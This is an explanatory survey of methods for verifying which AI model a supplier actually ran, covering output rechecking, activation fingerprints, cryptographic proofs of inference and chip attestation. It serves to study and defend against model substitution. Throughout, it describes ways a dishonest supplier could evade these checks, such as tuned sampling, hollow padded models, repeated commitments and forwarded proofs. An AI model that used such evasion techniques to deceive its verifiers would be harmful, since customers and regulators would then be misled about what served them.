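*DiFR* presents a method, Token-DiFR, that avoids this problem. The auditor feeds the model the prompt and the supplier's whole answer in one pass, instead of having it generate the answer again. The model's scores at each position are then based on the tokens the supplier actually returned, so one altered token does not spoil the rest of the comparison. Processing existing text is also three to five times as fast as generating it, because the chip can process all the tokens at once.

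If the supplier sampled the answer at random, the auditor has to repeat the random draws, which takes the same seed and the same sampling method. vLLM and many other serving programs add a random number to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The auditor adds the same random numbers and calculates a margin for each token:

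margin = (s_v + T × g_v) − (s_c + T × g_c)

Here s is a token's score, g is its random number and T is the temperature. The letter v marks the token the auditor's run picks, and c the token the supplier returned.

Suppose T is 1 and the scores are 10.0 for Yes and 9.8 for No. The model would return Yes about 55% of the time, so neither answer would look odd to a customer. But if the seed gives random numbers of 0.3 for Yes and 0.9 for No, the totals are 10.3 and 10.7, and the answer should be No. The margin is 0 if the supplier returned No and 0.4 if it returned Yes.

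Honest rounding usually produces small margins, because it changes the choice only in near ties. A different model or precision shifts the scores further. The auditor caps very large margins so that a few of them do not dominate the average, which is taken over many tokens. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the genuine model on several set-ups that count as honest and picks a value that their averages rarely exceed.

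### How many tokens it takes

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on Nvidia A100 and H200 chips, using 2,000 prompts and up to 512 tokens per answer. More than 98% of tokens matched between an honest supplier and the auditor. The Qwen model with 30 billion weights was the hardest to check. The table shows how well the method separated altered versions of that model from honest ones, counting only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of up to 1%. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

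| Change | 100 tokens | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, and storing them at 8 bits saves memory.)

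*DiFR* also reports detecting 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, whereas the rank test could not reliably detect them from text. The method needs so many tokens because an altered model often picks the same token as the original more than 95% of the time, so a short answer from a 4-bit copy may be exactly what the original would have written. The verdict therefore usually applies to a batch of answers rather than a single one.

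Sharing the seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler check measures only how likely the returned tokens were under the genuine model. The researchers got past this check by lowering the temperature of a 4-bit model until its answers looked as likely, on average, as the genuine model's. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model because the tokens did not fit the seed.

The results depend on which set-ups count as honest. When the researchers ran the 30-billion-weight Qwen model at full precision with different serving software (Hugging Face's), the average margin was 0.06, more than the 4-bit version's 0.05. They left the Hugging Face runs out of the honest group for their main results because including them would have made real changes harder to detect. When the auditor used the same chips and software as the supplier, the method detected even the small temperature change within a few thousand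 tokens.

At temperature zero there are no random draws, so an auditor can check an open-weight host without a shared seed. In November 2025, the researchers did this with five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit original, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest host could pass this check by using the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

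### Evidence from inside the model

A supplier can make checking more sensitive by sending some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its scores. Even small models produce thousands of these per token in the last layer alone. Activation-DiFR, the second method in *DiFR*, compresses them with a random projection:

f = P × a

The list a holds the activations, and P is a random matrix that supplier and auditor both generate from an agreed seed. The result f may have only two to 32 numbers, but lists of activations that are far apart usually stay far apart after compression. The auditor recomputes f and measures its distance from the supplier's version. For the 30-billion-weight Qwen model, four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights and about 16 to detect the 8-bit cache. The supplier and auditor do not need to share a sampling seed.

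In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the supplier keeps only the 128 largest activations from the last layer, once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. The supplier encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. The auditor runs the model over the text once and compares the values with the supplier's. Under one criterion, the auditor rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size.

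In the tests, honest runs on different chips and with different attention kernels never had more than 28 mismatches. Hidden instructions, such as one to praise tacos in every reply, caused at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model caused at least 125. TOPLOC also detected 16-bit computation when the supplier had promised 32-bit. But Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and warned that telling them apart may require matching hardware.

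Both methods require the auditor to run the full model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement by using a trusted platform. The platform trains a small network to turn the genuine model's activations into a label that depends on the prompt and a secret. The supplier runs part of this network and returns a vector of about 4 kilobytes per prompt. The user, who knows the secret, completes the calculation and checks the label. Activations from another model should give the wrong label.

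Without the secret, a supplier could work out the right label and construct a vector to match, an attack that succeeded 99.9% of the time in a test. Even with a secret, a supplier that collects several hundred genuine vectors can learn to imitate them, so the platform has to change the secret every 400 to 600 prompts. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues criticise this dependence on an intermediary and on fresh secrets in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

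SVIP wrongly flagged 3% to 4.4% of honest replies and missed at most 2.4% of substitutions. Users can reduce both errors by combining the results of about 30 prompts. However, the genuine models had 13 to 70 billion weights and the substitutes at most 7 billion, so these results do not show whether SVIP can detect a quantized copy of the genuine model.

| Method | What the supplier provides | What the checker runs | Changes detected in tests |
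|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Control of the seed, no extra data | The full model, once | Lower precision, wrong seed, some sampling faults |
| Activation-DiFR | Usually a few bytes per token or less | The full model, once | 4-bit weights, 8-bit cache |
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | The full model, once | Other models, hidden instructions, 16-bit instead of 32-bit |
| SVIP | About 4 kilobytes per prompt | Two small networks | Much smaller models |

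For a model with 13 billion weights, Ong and colleagues put the checking time at 81 milliseconds for TOPLOC and 5.6 for SVIP.

Matching activations do not prove that the genuine model wrote the answer, because a supplier can let a cheaper model write it, then run the genuine model over the finished text to produce them. TOPLOC cannot detect this. *DiFR* argues that the supplier saves nothing if it has to run the genuine model anyway, but a model processes existing text several times faster than it generates new text, so some saving could remain. SVIP's vector covers only the prompt, so the supplier would not even have to run the genuine model over the answer. *VeriLLM* (2025) proposes checking whether the genuine model would have chosen the returned tokens, which Token-DiFR also does.

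### Two suppliers and a referee

A customer who cannot run the model could send the same job to two suppliers and compare the results. If they differ, a referee has to find out which supplier is wrong without repeating the whole computation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed a method called refereed delegation for this in 2013.

In the version that Anchuri and colleagues describe, both suppliers commit to an ordered list of every intermediate result. Each entry includes a hash of all the entries before it. The referee compares the middle entries of the two lists. If they match, the first disagreement is in the second half. If not, it is in the middle entry or the first half. Each comparison halves the range left to search, so a computation with a billion steps takes about 30 rounds. At the end, the suppliers agree on everything that goes into one step but not on its result, and the referee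 computes that step.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to large models. Its referee recomputes only a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

The customer gets the correct result if at least one supplier is honest. If both return the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the customer accepts it. This could happen if both secretly use the same 4-bit copy of the model, or if they belong to the same owner, a risk that Sun and colleagues point out.

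Honest suppliers' results also have to match to the last digit, or rounding differences alone would start a dispute. Arun and colleagues wrote software that performs additions in the same order on every chip. It increased the running time of Llama 3.1 8B by 98% on an A100, so two suppliers together would need about four times the computing time of one ordinary run. The software supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU per supplier, whereas large models usually run at lower precision on several GPUs.

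*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows small differences instead. The supplier publishes a result, and anyone can challenge it within a set period. A challenge starts a search for the first operation where the difference is larger than rounding should cause. A calculated worst-case limit then settles the dispute, or a committee votes using tighter limits measured on real chips. The system slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. Up to 2.4% of simulated attacks got past the worst-case limits, and none got past the measured ones. But a challenger needs about as much computing power as the supplier, a majority of the committee has to be honest, and a false result goes unnoticed unless someone reruns the job.

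### What the auditor needs

Most customers of closed models such as Claude have neither the weights nor a seed to repeat the sampling. The developer has the weights and could check its own servers. The method in *DiFR* detected a simulated sampling fault that replaced 1% of Llama's tokens with random choices from the most likely tokens. Such a check might have helped Anthropic find its 2025 faults sooner.

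Open-weight hosts would have to let customers set the seed and disclose how they sample. Some hosts use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. An honest host may do this, but speculative decoding uses random numbers differently from ordinary sampling, so the host would have to record how it chose each token. The researchers outline a way to check speculative decoding but have not tested it.

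The auditor also needs the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions, because a missing line can make an honest supplier's answer fail the check. Customers can check their own conversations if the supplier discloses its system prompt. A regulator checking other people's requests would have to read private conversations or get permission to use them.

The auditor can recheck a random sample of answers rather than all of them, since this will probably catch a supplier that cheats often. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) adds that the risk of being caught can deter cheating, since a single detection may destroy a supplier's reputation. But random checks fail if the supplier can predict which answers will be checked and use the genuine model only for those.

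The auditor should therefore choose from answers that customers have already received, after the supplier has committed to its records. *ReplayAudit* (2026) proposes this order for checking outsourced fine-tuning, with the auditor using an unpredictable public source of random numbers to select the sample. The tested version used locally generated numbers instead.

Even a perfect match does not identify the hardware or the company that ran the model. TOPLOC accepted answers from an A100 when the auditor used an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and vice versa. A reseller can forward the prompt and seed to another host and return that host's answer and activations unchanged, and the auditor's calculation will still match.

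## Can a supplier prove which weights it ran without revealing them?

An auditor can recheck an answer by running the model again, but this requires a copy of the weights, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep secret. With cryptography, a supplier can instead publish a commitment to its weights and attach a proof that those weights produced a given answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. In 2026, researchers did this for a model with 400 billion weights. But a full proof still takes dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer, and most systems prove an integer version of the model instead of the one suppliers normally run.

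### Committing to the weights

To commit to its weights, the supplier can split them into blocks and hash each block. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until only one hash remains, the root of a Merkle tree. Changing a single weight would change the root, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of weights with the same root. The supplier can later reveal one block and show that it belongs to the committed weights by giving the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. With a million blocks, that takes about 20 hashes.

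If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the root from the files. If they are secret, the supplier mixes in random values before hashing so that the root reveals nothing about the weights.

The supplier then proves a statement of this form:

There are weights W such that Commit(W) = C and F(W, x, r) = y

C is the published commitment, x is the prompt, r is the random seed, y is the answer and F is the model's calculation. A proof is zero-knowledge if the checker learns nothing from it about the weights W except that the statement is true.

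### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication. The matrix puzzle in Monfared and colleagues' GPU tests relies on a shortcut for checking such work, known as Freivalds' test. Take these two matrices and their product:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

Suppose a supplier returns a matrix D that has 23 in place of 22. The checker picks a vector v and compares A(Bv) with Dv. With v = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), so the checker misses the error because the second column is multiplied by zero. With v = (1, 1), Bv is (11, 15) and A(Bv) is (41, 93), but Dv is (42, 93), so the checker detects the error.

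In this example the two sides differ by the second entry of v, so the checker misses the error only when that entry is 0. Proof systems can draw that entry at random from two billion possible values, which makes the chance of missing the error one in two billion.

However, the checker needs the matrices for this. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that a commitment alone does not let an auditor multiply secret weights by a vector. Many proof systems therefore use a related method, sumcheck, which leaves most of the computation to the supplier.

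For example, a supplier might claim that four secret numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 2, add up to 10. It groups them into two pairs, with sums of 4 and 6, and sends the checker the line 4 + 2t, which equals 4 at t = 0 and 6 at t = 1. The checker confirms that these two values add up to 10, then picks a random t, say 5, where the line gives 14. The supplier then draws a line through the first numbers of each pair, 3 + t, and another through the second numbers, 1 + t. At t = 5 these lines give 8 and 6, which add up to 14, so a claim about four numbers has become a claim about two. Another round leaves a single number, and the supplier shows that it follows from the committed data.

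A supplier that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false line. Two different lines cross at most once, so unless the checker picks the point where they cross, the supplier is left with a false claim about a shorter list. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products, so the lines become curves, but the principle is the same.

For other steps, such as calculating exponentials, the supplier proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. Most systems replace the checker's random choices with hashes of everything the supplier has sent so far. The supplier can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

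### From 13 billion weights to 400 billion

In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved, without revealing the weights, that answers came from particular models with up to 13 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that zkLLM's largest run took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on an A100 GPU. Solberg's own system is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token on a 32-billion-weight model, partly because it runs on a newer chip and does not hide the weights.

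In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on a single H100.

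A supplier using FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to its weights, and that commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it on an ordinary processor. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

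With that much overhead, a supplier could hardly prove every answer, but it could prove a few. Proving one in 1,000 would add about 7% to its computing bill. If an auditor picked those answers at random, it would need to check 299 of them to have a 95% chance of catching a supplier that used different weights for 1% of its answers. Reaching 299 checks would take about 300,000 requests.

Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, notes that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and if a supplier cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes.

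Because Claude helped build FlashProve, the team wrote its main security guarantees as machine-checked proofs in the language Lean. Pogorelec adds that someone still has to check by hand that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

The startup Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. According to Attestable's technical post, its system is limited to 16,000 tokens and integer matrix multiplication, and the speed figures are alpha results.

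### Proving every token of a reply

Solberg's Sable proves that an integer version of a model, with the committed weights, produced every token of a reply. The proof also covers random sampling and the rule for when to stop. The customer supplies a random number that helps set the seed, so the supplier cannot simply choose a seed that gives the answer it wants. The supplier could still refuse requests until a convenient seed came up, so Solberg suggests customers count refusals.

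Sable does its arithmetic with numbers that wrap around at 2,130,706,433, as the hours on a clock do at 12. This makes proofs faster but creates a way to cheat. On a clock, 7 + 8 gives 3, so a supplier that returned 3 as the ordinary sum of 7 and 8 would pass a check done in clock arithmetic. Sable therefore also proves that the numbers in each step are too small to wrap around.

The proof applies to an exact sequence of tokens, so the customer needs the supplier's system prompt, just as an auditor does when rerunning the model.

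Sable does not keep the weights secret. It stores them in an encoded form with twice as many numbers, and any half of these is enough to recover the original weights. Each proof reveals a small random part of the encoded weights, so a customer who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out every weight. For now, this limits Sable to open-weight models. Solberg plans to add a zero-knowledge layer but has not built it.

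At public rental prices for the GPU, a proof for Qwen2.5-32B costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384. The longer text costs more per token when proved as one sequence, because attention accounts for a larger share of the computation.

### Proving only part of the computation

A supplier can save work by proving only a random sample of the steps. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) had already proved each layer of a model's computation separately. Lim and Yong's method, sampled layerwise proofs, divides the computation into chunks. The supplier commits to all the numbers that pass from one chunk to the next, and only then learns which chunks it has to prove. It always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer.

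For Llama 2 70B, Lim and Yong divided the computation into 163 chunks and proved five of them: the two at the ends and three chosen at random from the other 161. If b of M candidate chunks are false and the auditor samples s of them, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s chunks from M. With a single false chunk and three samples, P is 3/161, or 1.9%. It would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to reach 95%. With eight false chunks and 20 samples, one audit catches the fault 66% of the time.

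A supplier that swaps the whole model will probably produce many false chunks. But changing the numbers between two otherwise correct chunks makes only those two false, so someone who tampers with a single answer has a good chance of avoiding detection.

If the sample depends only on the supplier's own commitments, a dishonest supplier can keep changing them until the sample misses the false chunks. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. To prevent these retries, the auditor has to add a random number after the supplier has committed, and accept only one commitment per request.

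For short texts, proving time depends mainly on the number of weights. On TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99 seconds. Lim and Yong therefore packed 12 requests into one proof, which took 182 seconds, less than a sixth of the time for 12 separate proofs. However, all 12 requests then depend on the same random sample of chunks.

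Anchuri and colleagues, whose method for settling disputes between two suppliers appeared in the previous section, also propose a much lighter check for a single supplier. The supplier commits to every activation in the computation. The checker picks one of the output values at random, and the supplier reveals it along with the values and weights that produced it. The checker then tests whether

a_j = φ(Σ_i w_ij a_i)

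Here a_j is the chosen value, the a_i are the values that feed into it, the w_ij are the weights and φ is a fixed function. The checker then picks one of the a_i at random and repeats the test on it, continuing until the path reaches the prompt.

Anchuri and colleagues follow a path through the model's layers because checks at random places worked poorly. When a supplier uses the wrong model, the discrepancies tend to appear only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer will usually pass.

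This method takes milliseconds, while full proofs take minutes, but its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee covers only substitute models that behave substantially differently from the promised one, so it does not cover a good 8-bit copy. In experiments on Llama 2 7B and an image classifier, several natural ways of forging the numbers failed. The team conjectures that forgery is hard in general but has not proved it. The supplier also reveals some weights and activations with each check.

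### The integer version and the model that runs

zkLLM, FlashProve, Sable and the sampled layerwise proofs all apply to integer calculations. Suppliers normally run models in floating point, where rounding makes honest results differ, but an exact proof needs a single correct result for each step. A supplier therefore has to serve customers the integer version, or risk being unable to prove some of its honest answers.

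Integer versions behave a little differently from the originals. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary 8-bit version. It scores 81.8% on the MMLU exam, and the original scores 83.2%. For FlashProve, Solberg cites disagreement at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Lim and Yong's first integer version of TinyLlama produced nonsense because it stored some intermediate values with only 12 bits. With about 24 bits, it agreed with the floating-point version about 85% of the time.

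Integer models aren't necessarily slow to serve. Solberg's software generated 27.5 tokens a second for a single request, slightly more than a standard 8-bit version on the same chip. With 32 requests at once, it ran at 79% of the standard version's speed, and its first token took 2.7 times as long to arrive as the standard version's.

According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a supplier creates a privacy problem if it serves a floating-point model and then proves an integer version of it. Whether the proof succeeds depends on hidden numbers inside the model, so someone who sends enough requests can learn about those numbers from which proofs fail.

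Song, an independent researcher, proposes a proof that tolerates rounding. The supplier runs its normal floating-point software, which records the numbers that enter and leave each step. A background program later commits to the record and proves a random sample of steps. Each proof recalculates the step's output from the recorded inputs and allows only as much error as rounding could cause. If a step should give 2.00 and rounding can explain a difference of 0.01, a recorded value of 2.008 passes and 2.05 fails. Errors do not build up, because every check starts from recorded inputs. In tests on five models, the method did not reject any of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix multiplication and related steps.

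In FlashProve-Next, the supplier commits to the weights, the hidden prompts and the sampling rule. The proof shows that the supplier has a record of a computation that fits this commitment and produced the reply. It also shows that the shares of bad steps and bad tokens are each below a public limit.

By default, both limits are 50%, so a supplier could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating is rarely this precise. Sending a whole request to a cheaper model makes every step wrong, and lowering the precision of all matrix multiplications put operations that account for 68% of the compute outside the tolerance.

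The default proof takes 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in total. If half of a group is bad, the probability that all 105 samples miss the bad half is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A supplier that tried 2⁶⁴ times would still succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴¹, less than one in a trillion. Lowering the limit on the bad share of a group from 50% to 10% raises the total to 2,073 samples and takes about 6.6 times as much work.

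Any tolerance also allows shortcuts that change the numbers no more than rounding does. Song tested this on a 4-billion-weight model by skipping the parts of a long text that had the least influence on each token. With texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a supplier that knew exactly which parts to skip could save 34% to 55% of the computation without failing the check. Recording one more value per step reduced the saving to between 19% and 37%.

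The systems' developers used different chips and text lengths, so the times below are only roughly comparable:

| System | What the proof covers | Model size | Proving | Checking | Covers floating-point serving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | By default, one token from an integer version | 400 billion weights | 223 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds | No |
| Sable | Every token from an integer version | 32 billion | 93 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | No |
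| Sampled layerwise proofs | 5 of 163 chunks of an integer version | 70 billion | 21 minutes | 46 seconds | No |
| Trace checks by Anchuri and colleagues | Random paths through the computation | 7 billion | Milliseconds | One weighted sum per layer for each path | Only with an allowance for rounding |
| FlashProve-Next | Random steps, within rounding error | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds | About 10 milliseconds for an 8-megabyte proof | Yes |

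FlashProve-Next is the only one of these designed for the way suppliers serve models now, but its main test used a model hundreds of times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick. In a narrower test on a 30-billion-weight model, a proof took 1.5 seconds, but that test used public weights.

### When the advertised size is hollow

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, July 2026) describes another weakness in proofs about secret weights. The supplier usually publishes the model's architecture, including the number and width of its layers, and commits to secret weights. The proof shows that the committed weights produce the answer when run through that architecture, but not that all the weights are useful.

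A dishonest supplier could therefore place a small model inside the architecture of a much larger one. Some of the extra layers would pass their input on unchanged, and much of the extra width would stay inactive. The padded model would give the same answers as the small one, so the supplier could run only the small model for customers and still produce valid proofs for the large one. If 60 of 80 advertised layers did nothing, for example, an answer would take about as much computation as one from a 20-layer model.

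The proofs would be sound, since the committed weights do produce those answers. The mistake is to treat a proof as evidence of size or effort. Gong and colleagues found this mistake in explanations by the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger and the market data company CoinGecko, which both describe such proofs as including details of a model's size.

The attack depends on the supplier's freedom to choose secret weights, so it does not apply if the weights are public or the commitment matches a known reference model. For a closed model, a trusted inspector could examine the weights once, confirm that they are not hollow and recompute the commitment. Customers would not need access to the weights.

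Gong and colleagues also mention behavioural tests, comparisons with reference models and monitoring of the running service. They did not test these methods, which might expose a supplier that greatly exaggerates its model's size. They conclude that a proof of a correct answer needs additional protection tying it to the amount of computation done.

A hollow model performs no better than the small model inside it, so a customer who cares about quality can test the model's performance directly. Size matters more if the price or a regulation depends on it. FlashProve-Next would not help verify the size, because it keeps the number and width of the layers secret.

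### Whose weights, and whose machine?

Even if the weights are not hollow, someone has to connect the commitment to the model's name. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". A supplier could commit to a cheap model, give it the name of an expensive one and still produce valid proofs for every answer. Solberg's design therefore requires customers to get the commitment from a public register, never from the server they are checking.

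Safety evaluations also need a link between the model tested and the model served. Constantin reports that Anthropic expects independent evaluators to use FlashProve to confirm that the two are the same. The evaluators have to collect proofs during their tests or calculate the commitment themselves from the weights. Customers then have to check their own answers against the same commitment. If the developer updates the weights, it needs a new commitment. If the commitment covers only the weights, the supplier could still serve customers with a different system prompt or different safety filters from those the evaluators tested.

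A proof does not identify the hardware either. Any machine with the weights and the necessary records can produce one. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not show which GPU did the work, and Lim and Yong write that proving a replay of the integer model is no evidence that an earlier floating-point run took place. A reseller can also pass on another company's proof, just as it can pass on activations.

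This limits another use Constantin describes, in which a regulator would check that a supplier's chips run only approved models. Proofs can show that particular answers came from an approved model, but a chip secretly running something else produces no proof for the regulator to check. To connect a computation to a particular machine, the regulator needs evidence from the machine itself, such as a statement signed by its chip.

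## Can a chip vouch for the model it runs?

Some server chips can sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software they are running. If that software also records which weights it loaded and which answer it produced, the attestation ties the answer to the weights and the hardware. The model runs at close to normal speed, and the weights can stay secret. But customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and in 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge attestations with equipment costing less than $1,000.

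### A closed-off part of the computer

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. The chip encrypts this part's memory and keeps other software out, including the operating system that controls the machine. Cloud companies usually offer it as a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100, have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU.

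Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, define an attestation as a signature over two values:

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

Here sk is a secret key the hardware protects, Hash(code) is a hash of the software in the closed-off part, and the nonce is a random number the customer picks for this request. The customer checks the signature with the matching public key. Without the nonce, a supplier could save one genuine attestation, replace the software and keep sending the saved one.

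### From the chip's key to an answer

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system that does this for language models on an Intel server with an H100. When the virtual machine starts, the chip hashes its initial contents, and the result is the machine's measurement. Software that loads later can go into a running record. FOSDEM (2026) conference slides give the rule for updating it:

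R_new = SHA384(R_old ‖ x)

SHA384 is a hash function, x stands for the new item, and ‖ means joining the two values. Each value of R depends on all the earlier ones, so the operator cannot erase an item from the record.

The customer sends a prompt and a nonce. The software in the virtual machine runs the model and hashes the prompt, the weights, the tokenizer and the answer. It puts the hashes and the nonce in a field that the chip signs together with the machine's measurement. In a chat, it also adds a hash of the earlier conversation.

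The GPU produces a separate signed report on its driver, firmware and settings, and the software adds this report to the evidence. At the start, the virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys for an encrypted connection, which ties their later traffic to the GPU that made the report.

Next, an Intel program on the same server confirms that the CPU's report was made there and signs it with a key that traces back to Intel. The customer checks this signature against Intel's certificates, confirms the nonce and compares the measurement with the known value for the software. Nvidia supplies the reference values for the GPU.

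Finally, the customer checks the hash of the weights. For an open-weight model, they can compare it with a hash of the published files. A match rules out a swapped file, including the 8-bit copies that tests on outputs often miss. A supplier that replaces one answer in 100 will have no valid report for that answer. A customer who keeps the report can check it months later, which would settle disputes about which version of a model wrote something.

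However, the hash of the weights comes from the software, not directly from the chip. A program could hash Llama's files but answer with another model. It could also load the genuine 16-bit weights, hash them and convert them to 8 bits. The customer therefore has to know what the measured program does and which settings it uses. This is possible if the program is open source and anyone who compiles it gets an identical file, because the customer can then calculate the expected measurement.

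Chantasantitam and colleagues found that the extra hashing and reports added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. In their tests on datasets, producing the signed report took about a second, which would be a long delay for a one-line answer. A supplier could avoid most of this delay by having the measured software create a signing key, attesting to that key once, and signing each answer with it.

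### What an ordinary report leaves out

A default deployment does not hash the model's weights. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the boot loader, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the hardware and the firmware among the things its reports cover. In the FOSDEM slides, three of TDX's four running records cover settings, the operating system and start-up files, and the fourth is reserved.

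The GPU's report does not show which model is running. An H100 in confidential mode can produce the same report whether it is running Llama 3.3 70B, a much smaller model or no model at all.

The CPU and GPU reports also come from independent sources. Intel runs a service that checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service. Two valid reports do not prove that the CPU and GPU are in the same computer, so the customer has to rely on the measured software to establish that.

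| What the customer wants to know | Evidence | What a standard deployment needs in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Is the CPU genuine, and which firmware did it start? | CPU report | Nothing |
| Is the GPU genuine and in confidential mode? | GPU report | A request to the GPU and a check against Nvidia's reference values |
| Which program serves the model? | Measurement of the program | A record of software loaded after start-up, and public code to compare it with |
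| Which weights did the program load? | Hash of the weights | A program that calculates and reports the hash |
| Did those weights produce this answer? | Hashes of the prompt and answer | A program that includes them in the report or signs each answer |
| Who holds the machine? | The owner's register or signature | Support from the hosting company |

Even the standard reports differ between cloud companies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, compares Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Google publishes its firmware but not the source code, so customers can confirm that they have it but cannot easily tell what it does. On Microsoft's Azure, the CPU's launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software, and the customer's operating system appears in a separate report. Amazon's Nitro system does not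 encrypt memory and relies on Amazon's signature instead of a chip maker's.

### Audited properties for secret weights

With a closed model, the customer has no file to hash. The developer could publish the expected hash, or digest, but Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that a match would only show that "something with this digest is running". The customer would still have to take the developer's word for what it is.

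Imamura's design, presented in October 2026, adds a second protected environment that tests the weights. Suppose a developer wants to show that a secret model scored 90% on a test of resistance to malicious instructions. An auditing program runs the test inside a confidential virtual machine with a suitable GPU. The chip then signs a certificate containing the hash of the weights, the test settings and the score.

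Later, the program that serves the model hashes the weights it loads and includes the result in its own attestation. If this hash matches the one from the audit, the customer knows, without ever seeing the weights, that the ones now in use are the ones that got the score. Both the auditing program and the serving program have to be open to inspection, or the customer would have to trust whoever wrote them.

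The developer runs the audit once and can use the certificate for any number of servers. If the chip maker revokes its trust in the firmware version behind the certificate, the developer has to run the audit again.

A developer could run many audits and publish only the good results, so Imamura recommends that customers specify the tests they require. Because the test's settings are public, a developer might also be able to train the model to do well on it. The design could also help with hollow models, since an auditing program could look for layers that do nothing, as a trusted inspector would, but without anyone seeing the weights.

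Imamura has not built the version for language models. The working prototype checks Python programs for security flaws and runs on a CPU.

### The cost on current hardware

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential mode slows a server with eight Nvidia B200s. They ran each workload with the mode on and off, using the same machine and disks. With it on, a well-configured server produced about 1% to 3% less output when answering prompts. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, produced about 1.5% less on four GPUs and 3% less on eight.

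Servers with standard software can slow down much more. In confidential mode, Qwen3-8B's output rate fell by 34% to 39% on an unmodified version of SGLang. The GPU normally starts on the next token while the previous one is still on its way to the CPU, but here it had to wait for the transfer. With Nvidia's patches, a larger Qwen model on one GPU typically slowed by about 1%, and by 6.5% in the worst case.

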